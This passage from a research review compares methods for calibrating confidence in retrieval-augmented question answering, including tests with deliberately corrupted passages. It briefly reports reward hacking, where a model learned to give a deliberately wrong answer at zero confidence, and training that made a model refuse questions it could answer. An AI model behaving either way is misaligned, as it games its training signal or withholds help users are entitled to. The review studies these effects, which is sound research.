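The researchers tested this on 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA questions. They removed a necessary fact, replaced the evidence with related or irrelevant text, or changed the answer so that the original evidence contradicted it. *SURE-RAG* scored 0.91 on macro-F1, the average across the three labels of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o scored 0.73, and averaging the small model's estimates over the passages scored 0.65. When the system answered only 30% of cases, the share of unsafe answers fell from 25.9% to 16.4%.

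A single network that read all the passages together scored 0.89, so the special features added little accuracy. Their main advantage is that a developer can see which feature led to a decision.

The result also depended on the test. On HaluBench, a benchmark of errors in model answers, *SURE-RAG* scored only 0.33 at detecting unsafe answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.74. An earlier version of the experiment, which used scientific claims, was even less informative, because a classifier that used only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high as *SURE-RAG*.

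Both systems fail on a misleading passage because they don't check whether it is true. The passage about Omicron Persei 8 is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so the label would raise the estimated chance that the copied answer is right. In *SURE-RAG*, the same passage would count as support. Qiu and colleagues did include contradictions, but they made them by changing the answer while keeping the evidence true.

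### Predicting which passages help

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, learn from the answering model's past mistakes. They give the model one passage at a time and record whether it answers correctly (a, which is 0 or 1) and how strongly the passage supports the answer (e, from 0 to 1). The average is the passage's utility:

utility = (a + e) / 2

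They then train a small network based on BERT, an early language model, to predict utility from the question and the passage. The network trains on pairs of passages for the same question and learns to give the more useful one a higher score. The training objective also rewards it for predicting whether the answering model will be right.

The network scores each retrieved passage, and the system uses the highest score as its confidence estimate. One test question asked who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba. Gemma 2 9B correctly answered Linda Davis when given a passage about the duet, but answered Trisha Yearwood when given a passage about one of Reba McEntire's later albums. The network gave the album passage a score of −3.91. Scores can be negative, so they are not probabilities. They can be used to rank answers, but not directly as the chance that each one is right.

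The next table compares the method with semantic entropy and P(True). The averages cover six question sets, including RefuNQ, whose questions are about things that don't exist.

| Model | Average AUROC: semantic entropy / P(True) / utility | RefuNQ: same methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 / 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.67 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.70 / 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.68 / 0.80 |

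Predicting utility also took much less computation. The network runs once per passage, whereas semantic entropy used ten sampled answers, and P(True) used those samples plus a long prompt with 20 examples. Utility's results were good, with the main exception of Llama on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.78 and P(True) scored 0.88.

Grading may explain part of the utility network's advantage. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata count a refusal as a wrong answer. Semantic entropy rates repeated refusals as confident, so they count as confident mistakes, while the utility network can learn to predict them. This could matter especially on RefuNQ, where a refusal is the right response. Users can already see when a model refuses, so predicting refusals is less useful to them than predicting wrong answers.

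The method still improved the accuracy of systems that declined some questions. When Gemma 2 27B answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores, its average accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. Under the same rule, Gemma 2 2B reached 68%, which is higher than the 27B model's accuracy when it answered every question.

The network's training includes whether the answer was true, which gives it some chance of recognising misleading passages. When the researchers left this out and ranked training passages only by how well they supported the answer, average AUROC on development questions fell by about 0.08 for all three models.

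But a passage that fully supports a wrong answer has a utility of 0.5, the same as one that leaves the model to answer correctly from memory. The training passages also came from ordinary Wikipedia searches, which seldom return passages with deliberate errors. The small network could detect a single changed name only if it had learned the correct one. Taking the highest score adds a further risk, because one convincing false passage can outweigh four accurate ones.

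### Choosing documents by the decisions they lead to

A passage that resembles the question doesn't always lead to a good answer. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) found that using the top nine documents retrieved by Contriever, instead of only the first, raised accuracy by 11%. Before the answering model writes anything, their system, CalibRAG, predicts which document will lead to a correct decision.

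One paper describes a user who asks a language model for a paragraph about melatonin and, after reading it, decides whether to take melatonin for jet lag. The relevant confidence here is the probability that the user's decision will be right.

Collecting thousands of human decisions would be expensive, so Jang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to simulate the user. They took questions from three public datasets and retrieved 20 documents for each question. For each document, the answering model wrote guidance and the simulated user made ten decisions. GPT-4o-mini graded these decisions, and the target was the fraction that were correct, such as 0.7 for seven correct decisions.

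The predictor is itself a Llama-3.1-8B model with a small number of extra trainable parameters. It reads the request and a document and outputs a probability f. Training minimises this loss, in which b is the target:

loss = −[b × ln f + (1 − b) × ln(1 − f)]

The loss is lowest when f equals b, so training pushes the predictor toward an accurate probability. The predictor also receives the temperature, a setting that controls how random the simulated user's decisions are. Without this input, the predictor was overconfident when decisions were more random.

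In use, CalibRAG scores the top 20 documents and keeps the one with the highest probability. If that probability is below 0.5, it can reword the query and search again. The answering model then writes guidance from the chosen document, and the user sees the guidance along with the probability.

On HotpotQA, CalibRAG had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than two existing methods of reordering search results:

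| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reranking model | 35.0% | 0.607 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| GPT-3.5 as reranker | 38.5% | 0.606 | 0.248 | 0.297 |
| CalibRAG | 42.4% | 0.725 | 0.106 | 0.206 |

Comparing ECE favors CalibRAG, because the other two methods produce relevance scores that were not designed as probabilities. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it depends only on the ranking, and CalibRAG was clearly better there too. Its Brier score was also better than the 0.244 it would have received for giving every answer a confidence of 42.4%.

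Results with Llama-2-7B as the answering model were weaker. CalibRAG's ECE was 0.258 on Natural Questions and 0.217 on WebQA, about half that of Self-RAG, a system that rates its own retrieved text. But its Brier scores of 0.287 and 0.262 were worse than the 0.234 and 0.241 it would have gotten by assigning every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy on that dataset.

The predictor also beat the other confidence methods on every measure when tested with a medical search system and three sets of medical questions that it hadn't seen in training. That is encouraging for developers who can't train a new predictor for each subject. However, all the users in these experiments were language models, and people might react differently to the same guidance and probability.

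CalibRAG can learn to avoid unhelpful documents because its training data includes both helpful and unhelpful ones for each question. Jang and colleagues didn't test it on planted errors. Choosing one document out of 20 could make such errors more dangerous, because a false passage that answers the question directly may look more promising than a true but vague one.

### Filtering by search score

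Discarding passages with low search scores takes less computation. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) set the cutoff by conformal prediction, which the URAG benchmark also uses to choose answer options. They collected passages from the correct source documents and chose a cutoff that about 90% of those passages would pass.

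Geissler and colleagues' procedure guarantees that the filter keeps about 90% of the right passages that the search finds. They describe this as a guarantee that a passage above the cutoff has a 90% chance of coming from the right source, but that doesn't follow, because the filter may also keep many wrong passages. On Natural Questions, 75% of all retrieved passages passed the filter.

Filtering raised the share of answers that a grading model accepted from 53.0% to 59.5% on a set of expert questions. On two sets of financial questions, it lowered the share from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7%. The search often failed to find the right passages in the financial sets, so the calibration data didn't represent those sets. The researchers propose checking for this problem before using the filter.

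A search score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true. The edited passage about Omicron Persei 8 would match about as well as the original, so the filter would treat the two alike.

### Separate estimates for faithful and unfaithful claims

Fadeeva and colleagues designed FRANQ to estimate whether a claim is true, not just whether the passages support it. FRANQ estimates the probability that the claim is true if it is faithful to the passages and the probability that it is true if it isn't. It then averages the two, weighting each by how likely that case is.

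For long answers, FRANQ first uses another language model to split the text into separate claims. It then makes three estimates for each one:

- The chance that the claim is faithful comes from AlignScore, a small model trained to compare claims with evidence.
- If the claim is faithful, its chance of being true comes from the probability that the answering model gave its tokens with the passages in the prompt.
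- If the claim is unfaithful, FRANQ removes the passages and calculates the probability of the same tokens from memory alone. The model doesn't have to write a new answer.

FRANQ treats a short answer as a single claim. It uses semantic entropy if the answer is faithful and the eigenvalue measure if it isn't.

These scores aren't on a common scale, so the best versions of FRANQ convert them to probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. If 70% of the training claims with scores near 0.9 were true, a new claim with that score gets a probability of about 0.7. The main version fits one curve to faithful claims and another to unfaithful ones.

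The published scores measure how well each method finds false answers, using the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). It is high when a method ranks most false answers above true ones as likely errors. These are averages over four sets of short questions:

| Model | FRANQ | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.631 | 0.629 (degree measure) |
| Falcon 3B | 0.711 | 0.705 (classifier using many uncertainty scores) |
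| Llama 8B | 0.647 | 0.640 (average token entropy) |
| Gemma 12B | 0.496 | 0.474 (classifier using many uncertainty scores) |

Only the gain for Gemma clearly exceeds the published margins of error. FRANQ's advantage is its consistency. The best competing method changed from model to model, so a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

Results on long answers were less consistent. The main version of FRANQ was best for Llama 3B and Falcon 3B, but a version with shared curves did much better for Gemma 4B, scoring 0.150 compared with the main version's 0.090. For Llama 8B, the highest token entropy in a claim was a better indicator of false claims than any version of FRANQ.

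FRANQ takes little data or computation to set up. Its performance on short questions levelled off at about 120 labelled answers, and fitting the curves took less than a second. For Llama 3B, the checks added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds the model took to answer. The checks require access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### When half the passages contain errors

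Fadeeva and colleagues also tested FRANQ on misleading passages. They had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors, such as a different date, person or place. They measured how useful each score was for rejecting wrong answers from Llama 3B, on a scale from 0 (no better than random rejection) to 1 (perfect).

| Score | Original passages | Half rewritten with errors |
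|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (support from passages) | 0.207 | −0.028 |
| Probability from memory | 0.247 | 0.412 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.525 | 0.447 |
| FRANQ | 0.541 | 0.478 |

Once the passages contained errors, their support for an answer no longer indicated whether it was true. The probability the model gave an answer without the passages became more useful, probably because that probability was low for the planted names and dates. This is strong evidence that a confidence score needs information from outside the passages when some of them may be false.

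FRANQ's own score is less reassuring because the researchers changed the method for this test. For faithful answers, they replaced semantic entropy with the probability from memory, which they found worked best. A developer would have to make that change before knowing which passages were false. Half the passages were also still accurate, so many questions probably had some true evidence. When unrelated text replaced half the passages, FRANQ scored 0.553, slightly ahead of the best competing method at 0.548.

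Memory worked better here than in GRAB-RAG, where Setiawan's conflict check rejected half of the correct answers given with supporting passages. One likely reason is that the check used two answers to make a yes-or-no decision. The probability from memory is graded, so a low probability can reduce confidence without rejecting the answer.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the passage

Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, train a model to make this comparison. Their method, LeMUQ, is for systems that answer questions about images using retrieved text. It records the probability of every token in an answer under four conditions: with the image and the passage, without the image, without the passage, and without either. A small language model then uses the question, passage, answer and probabilities to predict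 whether the answer is right.

LeMUQ's average AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.843 for a similar method trained only on the probabilities from the full prompt. But leaving out any one of the four sets of probabilities lowered the average by no more than 0.007. The four sets seem to contain much of the same information, so the experiment doesn't show how much the comparison with memory contributed by itself.

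Training the checker on 15,000 questions took 10 to 27 hours. It usually worked well with a different search system. But when Binz and colleagues trained it on answers from Qwen3-VL-4B and tested it on answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was between 0.669 and 0.718, and the simpler method did better in every case. A developer who changes the answering model may therefore have to train the checker again.

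Another way to get information from outside a passage is to search for different ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) introduces a method that rewords search queries, makes the model reconsider its reasoning and validates its answers, then measures whether the final answer changes. Across three datasets and five systems, the method raised AUROC by more than 5% on average over existing methods. Rewording the query helps when samples agree because they share one passage, although it won't help if every search returns the same error.

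*When to Trust* (2026) applies a related idea to knowledge graphs. It uses counterfactual prompts to test the quality of the retrieved facts and of the model's reasoning, and reports less overconfidence on two question sets with no loss of accuracy.

### What each method needs

All five main methods can use the absence of support to lower confidence or choose better passages. They place different demands on the developer.

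| Method | Labelled data | Access to the answering model | Main extra work per question | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support multiplier | 300 questions per dataset | Answers; token probabilities for entropy | An answer from memory, ten samples and three small checks | Lowers uncertainty about the copied answer |
| Sufficiency label with confidence | Graded answers for a regression | Answers and the model's own ratings | A sufficiency check and one or more confidence prompts | Can count as sufficient |
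| Passage utility | Graded answers for each model and task | Answers | One small-model run per passage | No direct test |
| FRANQ | About 120 short answers or 300 long-form claims | Token probabilities | Support check and uncertainty scores | Useful in one test, after a change to the method |
| CalibRAG | 20,870 synthetic examples | Answers, plus an open model to train as predictor | Scoring 20 documents with an 8-billion-parameter model | No direct test |

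For a commercial model that returns only text, the sufficiency label is probably the easiest to add. Training a utility predictor could be worthwhile for a system that handles many similar questions, since each later check takes little computation. Where false passages are a serious concern, the probability the model assigns to the answer without the passages is worth measuring, even if the developer uses none of the complete systems. Measuring it takes one extra run of the model and doesn't require generating any text.

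The methods that learn from graded answers also learn how reliable the passages were in their training data. If the document collection later becomes less accurate, the probabilities from FRANQ and CalibRAG will be too high until someone grades new answers and refits the methods.

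## Can models be trained to discount unhelpful passages?

Training has made small models better calibrated when some of the retrieved passages are unhelpful, and has taught them to decline to answer many questions they would otherwise get wrong. No study has shown that training teaches a model to doubt a false passage when nothing else in the prompt contradicts it.

Unlike the checks in the previous section, training changes the answering model, so the developer needs access to its weights. Once trained, the model can answer and report its confidence in a single run.

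### An early attempt, for accuracy only

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-13B on as few as 1,000 questions, each with one passage. The passage was equally likely to be the top Google result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. The target was always the right answer, so the model had to learn when to use the passage and when to ignore it.

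On Natural Questions, the model trained on the mixture got 33.8% right when given a random passage, about the same as a version trained and tested without passages (34.1%). A version trained only on top results got 31.4%. When given the top search result, the model trained on the mixture got 45.7%. Llama-2-70B, which is more than five times as large but did not have this training, got 42.4% at best.

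The researchers also examined questions that a model not trained to discount unhelpful passages got right from memory but wrong with a passage. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it was random, so learning not to copy would prevent only some of these errors.

Yoran and colleagues didn't measure confidence. A model that ignores a passage when choosing its answer may still become more confident because of it, as Qwen3-32B did with the Shakespeare extracts.

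### NOVA's three rules

Liu and colleagues found that unhelpful passages harm the calibration of stated confidence, so they designed a training method, NOVA, to repair it. NOVA starts from three rules. Here, f(q, P) is the answer and confidence a model gives to question q after reading passages P, and f(q, ∅) is what it gives from memory.

- *Conflict independence*: if P includes a misleading passage, the model should respond as it would from memory, so f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅).
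- *Noise invariance*: removing the irrelevant passages from P should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- *Parametric fallback*: if P has no supporting passage, the model should again respond from memory.

A model can't follow the first rule as written, because it doesn't know which passages are misleading. The prompt used in training therefore contains a practical version. The model labels a passage "highly relevant" if it states or strongly suggests an answer, right or wrong, and then counts those passages:

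| Highly relevant passages | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Two or more that contradict each other | Answer from memory |
| Two or more that agree | Answer from the passages |
| Exactly one | Answer from that passage |
| None | Answer from memory |

The prompt covers fewer cases than the formal rules. Suppose the model reads two sourdough recipes and one passage that gives Kang's home as Omicron Persei 8. It should answer from memory under the formal rules but answer "Omicron Persei 8" under the prompt. The same difference arises if two false passages agree.

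The training examples don't correct this, because every example with a misleading passage also includes the supporting one. NOVA can teach a model to detect when passages disagree, but not to discount an answer when the passages give no other. In Setiawan's GRAB-RAG experiment, the passages gave only one answer, and one edited passage was enough to make models answer.

### From 96,000 responses to 1,945 examples

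Liu and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA's training set and again used unhelpful passages written by Gemini. They put three passages in each prompt. Some prompts had the supporting passage and at least one misleading one, some had it with related or irrelevant ones, and some had no supporting passage.

Each of the four models then wrote 16 responses to every question, with some randomness in word choice. A response had to label the passages, apply the rules, and give an answer and a confidence. A program filtered the results without help from any other model. This is how many of Llama-3.1-8B's responses survived each step:

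| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| The program can extract the answer, confidence and labels | 78,200 |
| The passage labels are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning refers to the rules | 28,790 |
| Only the best-calibrated response to each question | 4,895 |
| Only questions that survived for all four models | 2,801 |
| Fewer examples from the largest group | 1,945 |

More than half of the readable responses mislabelled a passage or the group of passages. The check for rule-following is weak because it looks for wording such as "rules" and "Step 4", so a response that misapplied the rules could pass.

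The calibration filter has a more serious flaw. For each question, it keeps the response with the smallest squared gap between confidence and outcome, so the best possible score goes to a right answer at 100% confidence or a wrong one at 0%. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and is right once, at 100% confidence, and wrong 15 times, at 60%. The filter keeps the one right answer, which teaches the model to be certain when its confidence should be about 6%.

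The researchers then trained each model on its own surviving responses, using a method called LoRA that adjusts a small set of added parameters.

### What the training achieved

The table compares four treatments on a mix of supporting, misleading and uninformative passages. "Labels only" means training on the same answers and confidence scores without the reasoning. Each cell gives average expected calibration error (ECE) and then AUROC over four question sets.

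| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt, no training | Labels only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.353 / 0.686 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.315 / 0.722 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
| DeepSeek's Llama | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.440 / 0.603 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.517 / 0.573 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

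NOVA improved both measures for all four models, but each model's average ECE is still above 0.25, the level Liu and colleagues cite as unsatisfactory.

Training improved both ECE and AUROC. Putting the rules in the prompt without training achieved about half the average reduction in ECE that training did, and it lowered AUROC for three of the four models. Those models' confidence got closer to their accuracy overall but became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

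Training on labels alone helped the Llama and Qwen models but harmed the two DeepSeek models. Liu and colleagues conclude that NOVA works because it teaches models to reason about noise. That may be right, but training on labels alone removes the step-by-step reasoning along with the rules, and DeepSeek's models are built to reason at length before they answer. A fairer control would train on ordinary step-by-step responses that passed the same calibration filter but didn't mention the rules.

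The researchers also tried to separate the effects of the three rules by replacing the untrained model's responses with NOVA's for one type of prompt at a time. For Llama, average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.336 when they replaced the responses to prompts with two or more highly relevant passages, to 0.347 for prompts with none, and to 0.377 for prompts with exactly one. The improvement was smallest for this last group, in which the other passages were noise. This is consistent with the controlled experiments, where irrelevant text did modest harm. The test shows which prompts the improvement came from, but not which rule produced it, because the model had trained on all three.

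NOVA did even better with real search results. Average ECE across the four models fell from 0.464 to 0.318 with BM25 and from 0.492 to 0.300 with Contriever. Only Llama got below 0.25, with 0.249 for BM25 and 0.193 for Contriever. All four models got below 0.25 in a test with five synthetic passages per question (0.157 to 0.231), but that test was easier, and the untrained models started at 0.224 to 0.328. The gains with real search are good evidence that the models learned more than the style of Gemini's passages.

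Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points for three models and fell by about 5 for Llama, the one whose calibration improved most.

For DeepSeek's two models, measuring confidence by agreement between sampled answers worked better than NOVA and required no training. According to an appendix, this method gave the untrained models an average ECE of 0.190 and 0.170, compared with 0.311 and 0.344 for stated confidence with NOVA. NOVA did better on the other two models, and combining it with sampling lowered Llama's ECE to 0.177. Sampling requires several runs per question, which NOVA avoids.

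### When memory is out of date

On the question about Kang, the untrained Llama answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. After NOVA, the model followed the rule about conflicts. Because its three passages named three different planets, it set them all aside and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. Both answers were wrong, but the lower confidence reduced the squared error from 0.64 to 0.01. However, the correct answer, Rigel VII, was in the first passage, so picking one of the three planets at random would have been right a third of the time.

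Let m be the chance that the model's memory is right and s the chance that it would pick the right passage. Falling back on memory gives more right answers only when

m > s

and the rule makes no attempt to compare the two.

Suppose a town elects a new mayor after the model's training ends. One passage is a news report that names the new mayor, and another is an old council page that names the previous one. The passages contradict each other, so the model must answer from memory, and it remembers the previous mayor. Here m is zero, while s could be close to 1 for a reader who checks the dates.

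The confidence would probably be wrong too. The model may have seen the old mayor's name hundreds of times in training, and it is prompted to base its confidence on its own knowledge, so it could easily report 90%. The rule is meant to prevent confident errors, but here it would cause one even though the prompt contains the right answer.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that memory may be stale, especially on obscure or time-sensitive questions, but defend the rule as a trade-off that puts cautious confidence ahead of choosing the right source. That defence is reasonable for Kang, where the model's memory was poor and its confidence was low, but not for the mayor, because a model has no internal sign that a fact has changed since its training. A safer rule would lower the model's confidence in response to the conflict but still let it choose an answer using dates, sources or the number of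 passages on each side.

### Rewarding hesitation

Another approach, reinforcement learning, trains on the outcomes of a model's responses without judging the passages. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CalibraRL* to train Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, the model read the top five Wikipedia passages retrieved by a version of Contriever and wrote 32 responses, any of which could be "I don't know".

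An answer earns this reward:

reward = 2y − 1 − λ(c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 0.5. The confidence c is the average probability of the answer's tokens, so this method trains token-level confidence, whereas NOVA trains stated confidence.

| Answer | Confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Right and hesitant | 0.30 | 0.755 |
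| Wrong and hesitant | 0.30 | −1.045 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.95 | −1.451 |

The average penalty is smallest when c equals the answer's chance of being right, so the reward favours calibration. A wrong answer never gets a reward above −1, however low its stated confidence, so the model can't gain by being wrong on purpose. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained stated confidence with a similar squared penalty, and also tried a logarithmic one on a toy gambling task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give a deliberately wrong answer, naming an option that didn't exist ("−1") with a confidence of 0.

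The reward for "I don't know" depends on how the model's other responses to the same question turned out. Suppose C of them were right and W were wrong. Zhang and colleagues start by treating every possible success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on those results, which gives a Beta(1 + C, 1 + W) distribution. If q is the resulting probability that the true success rate is below one half, then

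reward for declining = 0.5 × (2q − 1)

If 28 of the 32 responses decline, one is right and three are wrong, q is 0.81 and each refusal gets a reward of 0.31. If three are right and one is wrong, each refusal gets a reward of −0.31. With three right and nine wrong, the success rate is 25%, as in the first case, but more answers support that estimate, so q rises to 0.95 and the reward to 0.45. If all 32 decline, the reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

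ECE fell on every dataset:

| Model | Natural Questions: before / after | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.318 / 0.193 | 0.147 / 0.133 | 0.433 / 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.444 / 0.266 | 0.239 / 0.172 | 0.513 / 0.338 |

Zhang and colleagues report this as a mean reduction of 30.8%, while the headline figure for NOVA is 10.9%. The two sound very different, but the first is a proportion and the second is in percentage points. Average ECE fell by 0.107 here and by 0.109 with NOVA. (The kinds of confidence differ, so this isn't a contest between the methods.)

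These figures cover only the questions a model answered, and training changed which questions it answered. The published scores imply that Llama answered 64% of Natural Questions before training and 39% after. The trained model is much better for users, because its wrong answers fell from 36.6% of all questions to 12.1%, while its right answers fell only from 27.5% to 26.5%.

The models seem to have lowered their ECE mostly by declining questions they would have got wrong and answering others more accurately, rather than by becoming less confident in the answers they gave. Averaged over both models and all three datasets, the accuracy of those answers rose by 16 percentage points, but ECE fell by only 11. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points.

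It is unclear how much the confidence penalty contributed. Without it, each model's average accuracy on the questions it answered fell, by 1.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, and the paper gives no ECE for that version. A simpler method called TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was about the same as *CalibraRL*'s for Llama (21.9 against 21.8) but lower for Qwen (15.4 against 20.9).

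Neither reward directly measures the quality of the passages, but passage quality can still affect training because all 32 responses to a question are based on the same five passages. If those passages are useless and the model doesn't know the answer, most of its answers will be wrong, and declining will earn a higher reward. The model may therefore learn to decline when passages look unhelpful. But a lucky guess from a bad passage gets the same reward as a well-supported answer given with the same confidence. Ordinary Wikipedia searches also rarely return planted errors, so the model gets little practice at spotting them.

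### Better refusals, worse calibration

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to decline to answer, using Qwen2.5-7B and the Chinese questions from their earlier experiments. *R-tuning* finds the questions that a model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". *In-context fine-tuning* trains the model with passages in the prompt.

The researchers tried several versions of the second method. In one, the passages were all unhelpful, and the target was the right answer if the model already knew it and a refusal if it didn't. In another, the prompt mixed supporting and unhelpful passages, and the target was always the right answer.

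The first two columns of results come from a test with ten unhelpful passages. The Brier scores count refusals as well as answers.

| Training | Right answers and justified refusals | Known questions refused | Brier, ten unhelpful | Brier, one supporting and nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 35.5% | 0.325 | 0.079 |
| R-tuning | 45.7% | 67.8% | 0.408 | 0.127 |
| In-context, unhelpful only | 62.0% | 27.0% | 0.216 | 0.164 |
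| In-context, mixed | 43.0% | 0% | 0.189 | 0.085 |

R-tuning raised the share of acceptable responses but made calibration worse. It also nearly doubled Qwen's refusals of questions it could answer. The model that was best calibrated when given unhelpful passages never refused a question. Refusing at the right times and having accurate confidence are evidently separate skills, so a developer can't infer one from testing the other.

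Training on unhelpful passages produced the most acceptable responses, but it hurt performance when a supporting passage was available. In that case, the share of acceptable responses fell from 86.3% without training to 78.7% with it, and the Brier score doubled. The model had learned to discount passages in general, including some it should have used. NOVA's training set mixes prompts with and without a supporting passage, which should reduce this risk, although Llama's loss of accuracy may be a milder form of the same problem.

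Zhou and colleagues then combined training with a check on uncertainty. The system measures how uncertain the model is without passages and how much that changes with them. It allows the model to refuse only if neither the model's own knowledge nor the passages seem to supply the answer. With the model trained on unhelpful passages, this raised acceptable responses from 62.0% to 72.9% and cut refusals of known questions from 27.0% to 17.6%. Every prompt in that test contained ten unhelpful passages, so the gain with a normal mix of search results could be smaller.

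### Beyond small models and short answers

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues left out models with 70 billion or more parameters because of the cost of training them, and proprietary models because outsiders can't train them the same way. Larger models may need the training less, or they may benefit more from NOVA's rules because they have more knowledge to fall back on, but nobody has tested either possibility.

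The answers are short. *CalibraRL* allows at most 16 tokens, and NOVA attaches one confidence score to each response. A page of text might contain 20 claims, three of them false, and a reader couldn't tell which three from a single percentage. Training for long answers would need a confidence score for each claim and a way to grade each one.

Calibration learned on one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another. The model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, which it was trained on, and 0.21 on six other datasets. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on TriviaQA and tested it on HotpotQA, it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. NOVA's training carried over better. It used only HotpotQA but improved calibration on nearly every combination of model and unfamiliar question set.

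Some researchers have turned to models that run their own searches. *DualStake* trains a search agent to state its confidence after each retrieval and after its answer. This substantially improved calibration without lowering accuracy across three models and eight question sets. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier confidence training teaches models to judge a single immediate output rather than whether an agent will eventually succeed at a long task.

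NOVA's rules would also be harder to apply in long searches. Comparing three passages for contradictions is easy, but an agent may read dozens of pages. Liu and colleagues expect that checking so much changing text for contradictions could take too much computation, and that models may overlook some of what they read.
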